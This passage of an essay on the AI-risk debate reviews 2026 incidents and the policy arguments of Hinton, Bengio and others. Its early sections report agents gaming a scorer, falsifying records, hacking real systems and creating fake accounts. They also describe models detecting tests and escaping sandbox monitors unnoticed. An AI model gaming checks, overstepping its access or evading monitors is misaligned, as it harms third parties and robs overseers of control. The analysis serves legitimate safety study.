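| Scale | About 700 agents, acting together | Seven runs, with one agent in each | 9 of 43 runs |
| What they were supposed to do | Break into a test program | Retrieve data in a fictional exercise | Retrieve data from a simulated network |
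| Main finding about motive | They wanted to learn how the scorer worked | They kept trying to finish the exercise and misread evidence that it was real | The model justified its attack with bad reasons for thinking its targets were simulated |

The third column covers runs of 10 to 34 hours. In the worst run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

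### What the investigators concluded about motive

METR and Redwood read the agents' written reasoning. Agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or login details that might be useful. The agents also worked on falsifying their own records, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained some falsified output, always in small tests. Greenblatt found that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people and were mostly trying to get past an automatic scorer.

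In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. In September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. It instead blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence.

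The company reached this view partly by restarting the models from points in the original runs and changing the evidence they saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often.

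Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, ran a similar experiment on UK AISI's incident, using simulated responses so that nobody could be harmed. In the original run, Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a volunteer's software project and created fake accounts to press for its approval. The researchers edited the model's summary of its work so far, inserting as many as 16 signs that the project's maintainer was a real person who was not part of the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the attack.

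After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16 edits, it still attacked every time the researchers let it continue. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they compared often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said an attack would do harm.

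In the disagreement over Thorstad's question to GPT-4o about cancer research, the gap between what these models said and did supports MIRI's view that good answers don't prove good values. But it doesn't prove that the models had hidden values of their own. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the gap may exist because safety training carries over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

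### Reckless, or after power?

An agent that does harm to finish a task is different from one with a lasting goal of gaining power. The first may steal a password because it needs one for its current task, while the second would want the password whatever its task was and would keep it for later. Nearly all the evidence from 2026 concerns the first kind of agent. METR (2026) had already concluded in June that agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the tasks or appear to do so. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

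This fits Shah's prediction that models would learn to pursue quick rewards. It does not look like deceptive alignment, because these agents cheated immediately and left a record from which investigators could reconstruct their actions.

Some of OpenAI's agents gave up or risked their own chance of passing so that others could learn about the scorer, which an agent concerned only with its own score should not do. Some of them had already seen a flag and believed that this disqualified them, so they may have had little to lose. The investigators could not test the explanation on the model mainly responsible, an internal prototype that OpenAI had deactivated. They also had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could redact unpublished information.

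The absence of power-seeking is evidence, but its strength depends on how much investigators can see. A system that waited before seeking power would produce fewer incidents to investigate. For now, models write down much of their reasoning, and a plan to gain lasting power would probably require a lot of reasoning.

### Two readings of the same events

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence. A commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. This is very close to what advocates mean by instrumental convergence. Russell's coffee robot also does harm only because it is trying to complete its task. Terrace similarly explained the chimpanzee Nim's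 signing as a way to get rewards such as an orange. That kind of explanation is less reassuring about 700 agents that can break into computers than about a chimpanzee, which can't do much damage.

Advocates read the incidents as support for the second, third and fourth steps of their argument. Models trained with a leading company's methods pursued a goal for days and found ways around obstacles. Their goal was a passing score rather than the honest result their developers wanted, and pursuing it led them to seek access and information that nobody had offered them.

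The other reading is that the containment failed and engineers can repair it. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI had unknowingly set impossible tasks and let its supposedly isolated agents share a software store. All the models had been told to hack something, and the Claude models ran without the safeguards of released products. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Repairs to the models themselves also seem to help. When Anthropic reconstructed the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time.

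Poor containment explains why the damage happened, but not why the models tried to do it. Better containment does not change what an agent is trying to do, and customers want agents that can use the internet. UK AISI's case is the hardest to explain as a containment failure, because the internet access was deliberate. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) accepts both that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves and that it still matters why the model misbehaved.

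Neither reading establishes the advocates' conclusion. The third step requires a mismatch so large that an AI would accept the ruin of humanity, whereas these models would harm a stranger for the sake of an exercise. That is worse than most sceptics expected of commercial models in 2026, but far from wanting to disempower everyone. Advocates can reply that a much more capable system might do far more harm with motives no worse than these. How much worse things could get depends on whether training on longer projects gives models longer-range goals, and these incidents don't show whether it does.

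### What became of "testing will catch it"

Every one of these incidents happened during a test, so testing did find some of this behaviour. But the tests were of hacking ability, and the behaviour harmed real people and companies before anyone stopped it. Anthropic concedes that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and in which some signs pointed to a simulation and others to the real world.

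Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set from runs that also had internet access. A second search covered about 481 million and found nothing else as serious. This is good evidence that such incidents are rare across Anthropic's testing and training. It doesn't give a failure rate for other situations, because most of the runs searched offered no comparable opportunity to do harm.

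Models also increasingly notice that they may be in a test. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for UK AISI, reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to a Chinese account of the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated.

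Summerfield and colleagues had objected to the phrase "evaluation awareness" because the evidence then came from asking models to classify transcripts. A model could do this without recognizing that it was being tested itself, just as a program can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones without detecting where its own computer is. The objection mostly doesn't apply to the newer evidence, in which models bring up the possibility that they are being tested without being asked. But a model can consider that possibility without believing it, and a model that always suspected a test and always behaved well as a result would be quite safe.

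Suspecting a test can make a model behave better or worse. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models generally do not attack when they suspect a test of their alignment, and think this may explain part of Opus 5.5's better record. But in the incidents, models used the belief that everything was simulated as an excuse to attack. A model may therefore do well on a test only because it recognised a test of its alignment, or badly only because it took the test for a harmless game. Developers still can't dismiss the bad results, because models have also treated the real world as a game.

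Monitoring models as they work has become harder too. UK AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, against less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

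A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can do better, but not always. Anthropic found that one such monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. The company's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. Newer models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

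### What became of "we can switch it off"

This was still true in 2026, when OpenAI chose to pause some of its training despite strong commercial reasons to continue. After the Hugging Face attack, and with early evidence that its next model might be dangerously good at hacking, it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It also put its largest training run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

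An off switch is useful only if people know when to use it. OpenAI's agents set up their main message board on 8 July and began the attack on 11 July. Many of their runs ended early on 12 July, and METR could not find out why. According to OpenAI's account, which Greenblatt relays, the intrusion into the company's own systems went on after 13 July, and from May onwards agents in training had exchanged messages on boards that nobody had approved. One of Anthropic's incidents took place in January, but the company did not discover it until August, the kind of delay Wiener warned about in 1960.

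OpenAI's new rules are meant to shorten the delay. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), automatic monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff must pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That should help against agents as conspicuous as those of July, provided the monitors detect the behaviour. But a pause in training doesn't test what a system would do if it foresaw the pause and had a reason to prevent it.

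## 2023 to 2026: "Even if the risk is real, we should not slow down"

A company that pauses its training loses time to its rivals, and a country that does so may lose more. Before 2023, few of the best-known builders of AI thought the danger was close enough to justify that loss. That year Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public about the technology they had helped to invent, and more of the argument shifted to what to do about the danger.

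### Hinton and the advantage of being digital

Hinton announced in May 2023 that he was leaving Google, partly because he was 75 and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence, as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He had long assumed that computer models were less powerful than the brain. "I have suddenly switched my views", he said in an interview that Fortune (2023) quotes. He now thought that machines were very close to human intelligence and would go far beyond it.

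Hinton credited his own research, in remarks collected on a page of notes called *Geoffrey Hinton*. At Google he had tried to design language models for analog hardware, which would use much less power, and the work made him realise that digital models can share knowledge in a way brains can't. Thousands of computers can run exact copies of one network and share whatever any of them learns, whereas Hinton has to explain quantum mechanics to a colleague slowly, in words.

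Bengio later quantified this difference by citing the rate of human speech, about 39 bits a second. At that rate, a person would need about 13,000 years to pass on a network's trillion weights, at 16 bits each, while a fast link in a data centre can transfer them in minutes.

MIRI had already used this idea against Cegłowski in 2017, but by 2023 networks had become good enough for the sharing to matter. The comparison supports only the first step of the danger-by-default argument, and Hinton relied on instrumental convergence for the later steps. He had no solution. He thought it might be rational to stop developing AI, but naive to expect that to happen, because companies and countries were competing.

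### Bengio, who had already heard the argument

Bengio had defended Russell in the 2019 Facebook thread and had read a draft of his book *Human Compatible*. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls that he understood the argument intellectually and was glad that some people studied AI safety, but kept trying to give neural networks the ability to reason.

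Bengio thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel like a threat. He also thought future AI would probably work so differently that nobody could yet design safeguards for it. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he has an imaginary sceptic ask whether anyone could have worked out rules for air safety before the Wright brothers flew. He answers, "I used to think exactly like this".

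When ChatGPT appeared, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by its abilities than reassured by its failures. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although its developers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. This was evidence against his own papers, in which he had argued that such systems lacked something they needed for reasoning. He had also spent two years on a method that might supply it, so he could imagine how the remaining gap might close. He cut his estimate for superhuman AI from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20. He gives 90 per cent confidence in that range in one of his essays and 95 per cent in the other, which suggests that it is a judgement rather than a calculation.

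In the spring of 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He found the change painful because it meant asking whether his life's work had been harmful. He suspects that this kind of discomfort leads researchers to accept reassuring arguments too easily, though he adds that he and others on his side have biases too.

Advocates can't count this as a simple success for their argument. Bengio heard it from Russell, one of the people best able to make it, and carried on as before, much like the researchers in Gates's study who accepted the alignment argument but did not want to work on it. He changed course when AI improved. But LeCun saw the same models and was not alarmed, so the argument had probably prepared Bengio to see the improvement as a danger.

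### The Munk debate

At a Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, opposed them.

LeCun and Mitchell disagreed with each other almost as much as with their opponents. LeCun thought human-level AI might be possible within 5 to 20 years, though not through language models, and he expected engineers to keep it under control. Mitchell thought that AI that could cause a catastrophe was nowhere in sight and that talking about it was harmful. Bengio and Tegmark mostly argued that people should prepare for the danger because nobody could rule it out.

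Part of the quarrel with LeCun was over the word "threat". He denied there was a threat because he expected people to deal with it, while Bengio wanted people to recognise the threat so that they would deal with it. Shah and his critics disagreed in the same way over the word "default".

Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience agreed with the motion and 33 per cent disagreed, and 92 per cent said they might change their minds. The organiser's results page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), records a 3-point swing to LeCun and Mitchell, which would leave about 64 per cent in favour. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* gives 4 points, and another account gives 6. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote by email, and it is unclear how many did.

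Munk Debates (2023) also said that only 3 per cent of the audience had changed their opinions, but a net swing doesn't show how many people switched. If 9 per cent of the people on each side had switched, the motion would have lost about 6 points and gained about 3, because more people supported it to begin with. That is also a net swing of 3 points, although neither side would have been more persuasive than the other. Even if everyone had voted, the result would be little evidence of who argued better, and no evidence of what AI researchers think.

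All four speakers kept returning to policy, although the motion did not mention it. A year later, after many more arguments with LeCun and others, Bengio published a list of objections with his replies. About half of the objections concern whether to act.

### What a delay costs and what it buys

The simplest reason not to slow down is that people are dying of diseases that better AI might help to cure. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio accepts that the benefits could be extraordinary. He replies that a longer life is not worth a risk that everyone dies or loses their freedom, and that it may be worth waiting a little longer for a cure for cancer. He also points out that many of those who want to go faster are rich people and companies that stand to profit. That is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but patients also have reason to want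 faster progress.

About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI would prevent 5 per cent of those deaths, a year's delay would, as a rough estimate, lead to 3 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.04 percentage points. The size of the risk therefore matters less here than how much the delay would reduce it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent might oppose the delay because they think researchers would learn nothing useful in a year, while someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent might support the delay because they think it would halve the risk. Few surveys of researchers have included questions about how much a delay would reduce the risk.

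Other critics call this style of reasoning a Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because the possible loss, hell, is infinite, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. The critics object that anyone can invent an unlikely threat of a huge loss, and a person who accepted every such argument would have to obey every such threat. Bengio answers that the probability is not tiny. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, and people take precautions against much less likely disasters.

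His 2023 question list includes a way for readers to make their own estimate. They give a probability to each of four statements:

- **A:** within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** if so, someone will deliberately tell it to do something catastrophic.
- **C:** if A is true, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
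- **D:** if B or C happens, existing defences will still protect us.

The risk is then

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

With 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.9 for D, the result is 3 per cent. Someone who thinks misalignment is impossible can set C to zero and still get 1 per cent, because a person could order a perfectly obedient AI to kill people. Carlsmith's premises describe only one route to catastrophe, so rejecting any one premise removes all the risk he estimated. Bengio's formula includes two routes, but he assumes that they are independent and that the same defences work equally well against both.

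The critics can reply that all four numbers are guesses. Hinton agrees, and said in September 2026 that experts were guessing at the odds (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*). Bengio thinks the survey figure is a useful signal but not enough to decide policy by itself. He recalls that in 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10 per cent and thought the cautious thing was to play it down, while Leo Szilard thought the cautious thing was to assume it would happen. Szilard's kind of caution suits someone deciding what to prepare for, even if Fermi's suits a scientist deciding what to believe. So the comparison with Pascal is not a good reason to ignore the risk, though it is a fair warning against accepting any measure, regardless of its drawbacks, because the stakes are high.

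### "It distracts from present harms"

Legislators, journalists and regulators have limited time, and if they spend it on machines that do not exist, they ask companies fewer questions about biased decisions, lost privacy and misinformation. Warnings of doom may also help those companies by making their products sound immensely powerful and their executives seem like the natural people to consult. Mitchell made this objection in the Munk debate, and the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru is one of its best-known supporters.

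For this reason, people have asked Bengio to stop talking about catastrophe. He replies that nobody tells climate campaigners to keep quiet for the sake of child labourers. He also thinks people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones both want public oversight of the same companies, and that their quarrel mainly helps those who want no regulation.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the objection as a formal argument, looked for evidence for each premise, and concluded that the claims were largely unsupported. The success of ChatGPT explains the nearly eightfold rise in generative AI investment from 2022, to $25.2 billion, better than talk of extinction does. California's governor signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models,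 the opposite of what we would expect if the objection were right. Public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, but readers can check the evidence.

Steady interest in AI ethics does not show how much interest there would have been if extinction had stayed out of the news. Swoboda and colleagues also acknowledge some real trade-offs. Removing bias and abuse from training data, for example, helps with present harms but may do little to prevent a takeover. Whether the two concerns conflict depends on the proposal. Outside inspection of AI companies could address both, while a grant for research on superintelligence addresses only the risk of catastrophe.

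The objection also assumes that the danger is small. A substantial chance of AI killing everyone would not be a distraction from more important matters, so anyone who makes this objection still has to answer the case for risk.

### "Companies and existing law will deal with it"

Companies that hurt their customers break existing laws, lose sales and pay damages. Engineers also don't want to build something that kills them. A new regulator might add only delay and paperwork, and its staff would know less about AI than the people they regulate.

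Bengio replies that companies often profit from activities that harm other people. He mentions fossil fuels and thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960. He presents the thalidomide case as predating the FDA, the American drug regulator, but the FDA already existed and kept the drug off the American market by refusing to approve it. The example therefore supports regulation better than he suggests.

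He also doubts that laws written for people would restrain a superhuman AI. Developers give a system a goal and, in ordinary language, a rough description of what it must not do. Nothing goes wrong when the system can easily achieve the goal within those limits, but otherwise it has to search for an action that satisfies both, and the search tends to find loopholes, as a company's lawyers do. The incidents of 2026 fit this account fairly well, since many of the OpenAI agents that looked for a way to cheat had been given tasks they could not complete honestly.

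Legislators close loopholes after someone finds them, and this has worked well enough for tax law. Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to correct their mistakes with a superintelligence. But they do get those chances with present AI, and a defender of existing law could say that rules written after real accidents are usually better than rules written in advance. This reply is strong as long as the accidents remain small enough to learn from.

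### "China will get there first"

Many people who accept every step of the danger-by-default argument still oppose slowing down, because if the United States slows down and China does not, an authoritarian government may end up with the most powerful technology in history. Bengio takes this objection more seriously than most of the others on his list, and calls the situation a tragic dilemma. He replies that an AI nobody controls is a disaster for both countries, so both have a reason to avoid building one.

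A shared interest isn't always enough to make governments keep an agreement to slow down. Suppose a government values winning the race at 1, an even split of the benefits at 0.5, coming second at 0, and a loss of human control at −9. If its rival has agreed to slow down, the government can race alone, and it will win unless it loses control, which has probability r. Racing is then worth (1 − r) − 9r, or 1 − 10r, which beats an even split only if r is below 5 per cent. The government will therefore keep the agreement if it believes the risk is higher than that.

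Now suppose the rival is racing anyway, with a 10 per cent chance of losing control. Standing aside is worth −0.9 to the government. If racing gives the government an even chance of winning and leaves the chance of losing control at 10 per cent, racing is worth −0.45, so it should race even though it believes the danger is real. But if a closer race makes both sides careless and raises that chance to 20 per cent, racing is worth −1.4, and the government should stand aside.

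So the objection is strongest when neither side can check what the other is doing and one more competitor adds little to the danger. Bengio addresses the problem of checking. Software is easy to hide, but only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and engineers might design chips that run only approved programs. He admits that this would fail if someone found a way to train powerful AI with far less computing power. He also fears that governments will give more weight to the familiar danger of a foreign rival than to losing control of AI, which has never happened.

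### "Open release is safer"

When a company releases a model openly, it publishes the weights, so anyone can run, study or further train the model. Academics have done much of their safety research on such models. Open release also keeps a handful of companies from controlling a technology that everyone depends on. LeCun argued for open release in the Munk debate, and defenders often add that if everybody has powerful AI, the good users will defeat the bad ones because there are far more of them.

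Bengio accepts that open release may currently do more good than harm, but he expects this to change. An owner's good intentions do not guarantee that an AI will behave well. Defenders may also lose even if they outnumber attackers, because some weapons favour the attacker. For example, someone can develop a virus in secret and release it everywhere at once, while defenders still have to find a treatment. A company can repair a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded. In a Nobel Prize interview, *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton calls releasing the weights of large models "crazy", because one malicious person could retrain such a model to help design a disease.

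These replies don't resolve the worry about concentrated power, which Bengio shares. He would give researchers controlled access to closed models and put representatives of the public on the boards of the companies that build them. Supporters of open release can fairly object that they would be giving up an existing protection for safeguards that nobody has put in place.

### "We will have chances to stop"

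Swoboda and colleagues also examine the argument that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, greed and gullibility, so we should work on those and leave superintelligence alone. They agree that reducing these failings would prevent many harms. But if every mistake in building AI counts as a human failing, the advice to reduce human failings amounts to advice to avoid mistakes. To learn which mistakes matter most, people would have to study the catastrophic scenarios that they would ignore if they accepted the argument.

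The other argument is that people would have many chances to stop before a disaster. For one to happen, they would have to build a superintelligence, automate the economy that supplies its chips and electricity, give it access to weapons, and then fail to turn it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker says people can avoid the danger of a malevolent, tamper-proof computer by not building one.

Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints are unreliable because a superintelligence could manipulate people and markets to get whatever it lacked. This follows almost directly from their definition of superintelligence, an intellect far better than people at nearly everything, including persuasion. The argument is less convincing for AI only somewhat more capable than people, because it would depend for years on power stations and chip factories run by people.

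The earliest checkpoint, the decision whether to build such a machine at all, is different. They note that the 2023 call for a six-month pause was an attempt to use it. Anyone who relies on Pinker's advice needs people to be able to stop, and so has a reason to support the tools that would make stopping possible. An argument first offered as a reason not to worry therefore comes close to the case for being able to slow down.

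### A ban or a normal technology

Two works published in 2025 recommend nearly opposite policies. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, calls for an international treaty to stop the development of more capable AI. Nobody could own more than a small number of advanced chips without monitoring, and governments would use force if necessary to uphold these rules. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, and that drastic measures to prevent superintelligence would do more harm than good.

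Narayanan and Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from the slower work of building products and getting organisations to change how they operate. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers. People adopt AI even more slowly in risky fields, and they have reason to be cautious. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases when researchers checked it in a hospital.

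They also distinguish intelligence from power. An AI has only the access people give it, so they favor familiar controls such as limited permissions, audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, because an AI would have to prove reliable in many minor jobs before anyone trusted it with an important one. They would rather make society resilient to a range of failures than restrict AI to a few approved developers, because they think restriction would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

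Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs, and to running a nuclear reactor, where events can move faster than the operators can respond. The book's website, which answers readers' objections chapter by chapter, makes the point that developers must align an AI before it can overpower them. That applies here too, because an AI's good conduct in minor jobs is poor evidence of how it will behave once it no longer needs anyone's trust.

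| Crux | Yudkowsky and Soares | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| How fast could AI gain power? | Perhaps too fast for anyone to respond | At the pace at which organisations adopt it, over decades |
| Where does its power come from? | Its intelligence, which would find ways to get resources | The access and resources that people choose to give it |
| Can people control an AI with bad goals? | Not once it is superintelligent | Usually, with ordinary safety engineering |
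| Do smaller failures teach enough? | No, because the decisive test happens only once | Yes, because reliability has to come before wide use |

Events since 2025 have not settled these questions. AI has advanced in mathematics and programming faster than most experts expected, but Narayanan and Kapoor never denied that methods could improve quickly. Epoch AI found that no model met its standard for employees, which fits their view that real work is much harder to automate than tests suggest.

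Their argument is weakest inside the AI companies. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not delay a company that uses its own AI to build the next model, since it needs no customer's permission. Slow adoption also did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents carried it out during a test, before any customer had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that AI research has its own bottlenecks, as Chollet argued in 2017, and METR's evidence on faster research at Anthropic does not yet show whether those bottlenecks will keep limiting progress.

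Yudkowsky and Soares's argument has a different weakness in that much of it depends on a single decisive moment. If power passes to AI gradually, people may get many more chances to correct mistakes than the book allows. Neither work gives good grounds for certainty, but the case for a ban is much stronger on the book's assumptions than on the other work's.

### Where the builders stand in late 2026

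On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. The signers include Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They write that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that this could make AI improve faster than people can understand or control it, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone.

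The signers want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier", so that slowing down becomes possible if people decide they need it. Some headlines described the statement as a call for a slowdown, including ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), but a person could sign it while believing that AI should go at full speed today. The request also directly answers the objection about China, since an agreement that nobody can check is worth little to either side.

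Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has gone further. In January 2026 he published a 20,000-word essay on the dangers of AI (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares politicians to Tolkien's Treebeard, a wise tree who needs a whole day to say hello. In September he called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk. He opposes a general pause, but his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

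The wait is short but not trivial, because at the doubling rate METR found, the length of the tasks AI can complete grows by a factor of about 1.5 in 60 days and 1.8 in 90. But Anthropic took from January to August to discover one of its own incidents, so a 90-day wait would help only if investigators worked much faster than that.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping the rules for its own benefit, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers that a small competitor can't, and a rule that slows everyone may protect whoever is ahead. But the waiting period would fall on the companies with the strongest models, including Amodei's own. Amodei's motives can't show whether the rules are good. It is more useful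 to ask which parts would burden small companies that pose little danger, and to exempt those companies.

Hinton joined the calls to slow down in September, but he does not expect AI to stop and does not think it should. In an October interview, he described using GPT to test a 30-year-old idea of his in minutes instead of a week. He also proposed that companies should have to prove an advanced model safe before releasing it, as drug companies do, and thought governments might have only a year or two to prepare (Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) gives an account in Chinese). Approval before release would have come too late to prevent the worst incidents of 2026, which happened in tests inside companies. Amodei's plan also covers training. Bengio's view remains bleaker, as the CBS News headline *“We're racing towards huge dangers,” AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* indicates.

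Other researchers, including LeCun, still reject the premise that the risk is real. In 2024 Mitchell doubted that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, according to an interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote. People who hold such views think the debate about how to pace AI addresses a problem that does not exist, so answering the objections to action will not persuade them.

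### What changed their minds

Capability gains explain the most. Bengio had known the argument for years but acted only after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Hinton cited the power of digital models as his reason. The employees' statement is about automated research and mentions no incident, and most of the comments prominent signers added are about the speed of progress.

Better models alone can't explain the change, because LeCun and Mitchell saw them too and did not change their minds. The median researcher's estimate of the risk also did not rise between 2016 and 2023. Seeing AI improve seems to have made the danger urgent for people who already found the argument plausible, and to have affected others much less. If so, the argument was necessary for the change but not sufficient.

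Hinton and Bengio changed their minds three years before the serious incidents, so incidents can't explain why they did. Incidents may help to explain the timing of the employees' statement in 2026, which was published about two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. ABC7 Los Angeles connected the two in a caption. But collecting more than a thousand signatures takes time, so the organisers may have started before the attack, and nobody has asked the signers what persuaded them.

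Self-interest is a poor explanation for the warnings of Hinton, who left a senior job to speak freely, and Bengio, who had to question the value of his own research. It is harder to rule out for company leaders, who may gain from rules that bind their competitors. But self-interest could also influence the other side, because companies profit from going faster and researchers who dismiss the danger can continue their work undisturbed.
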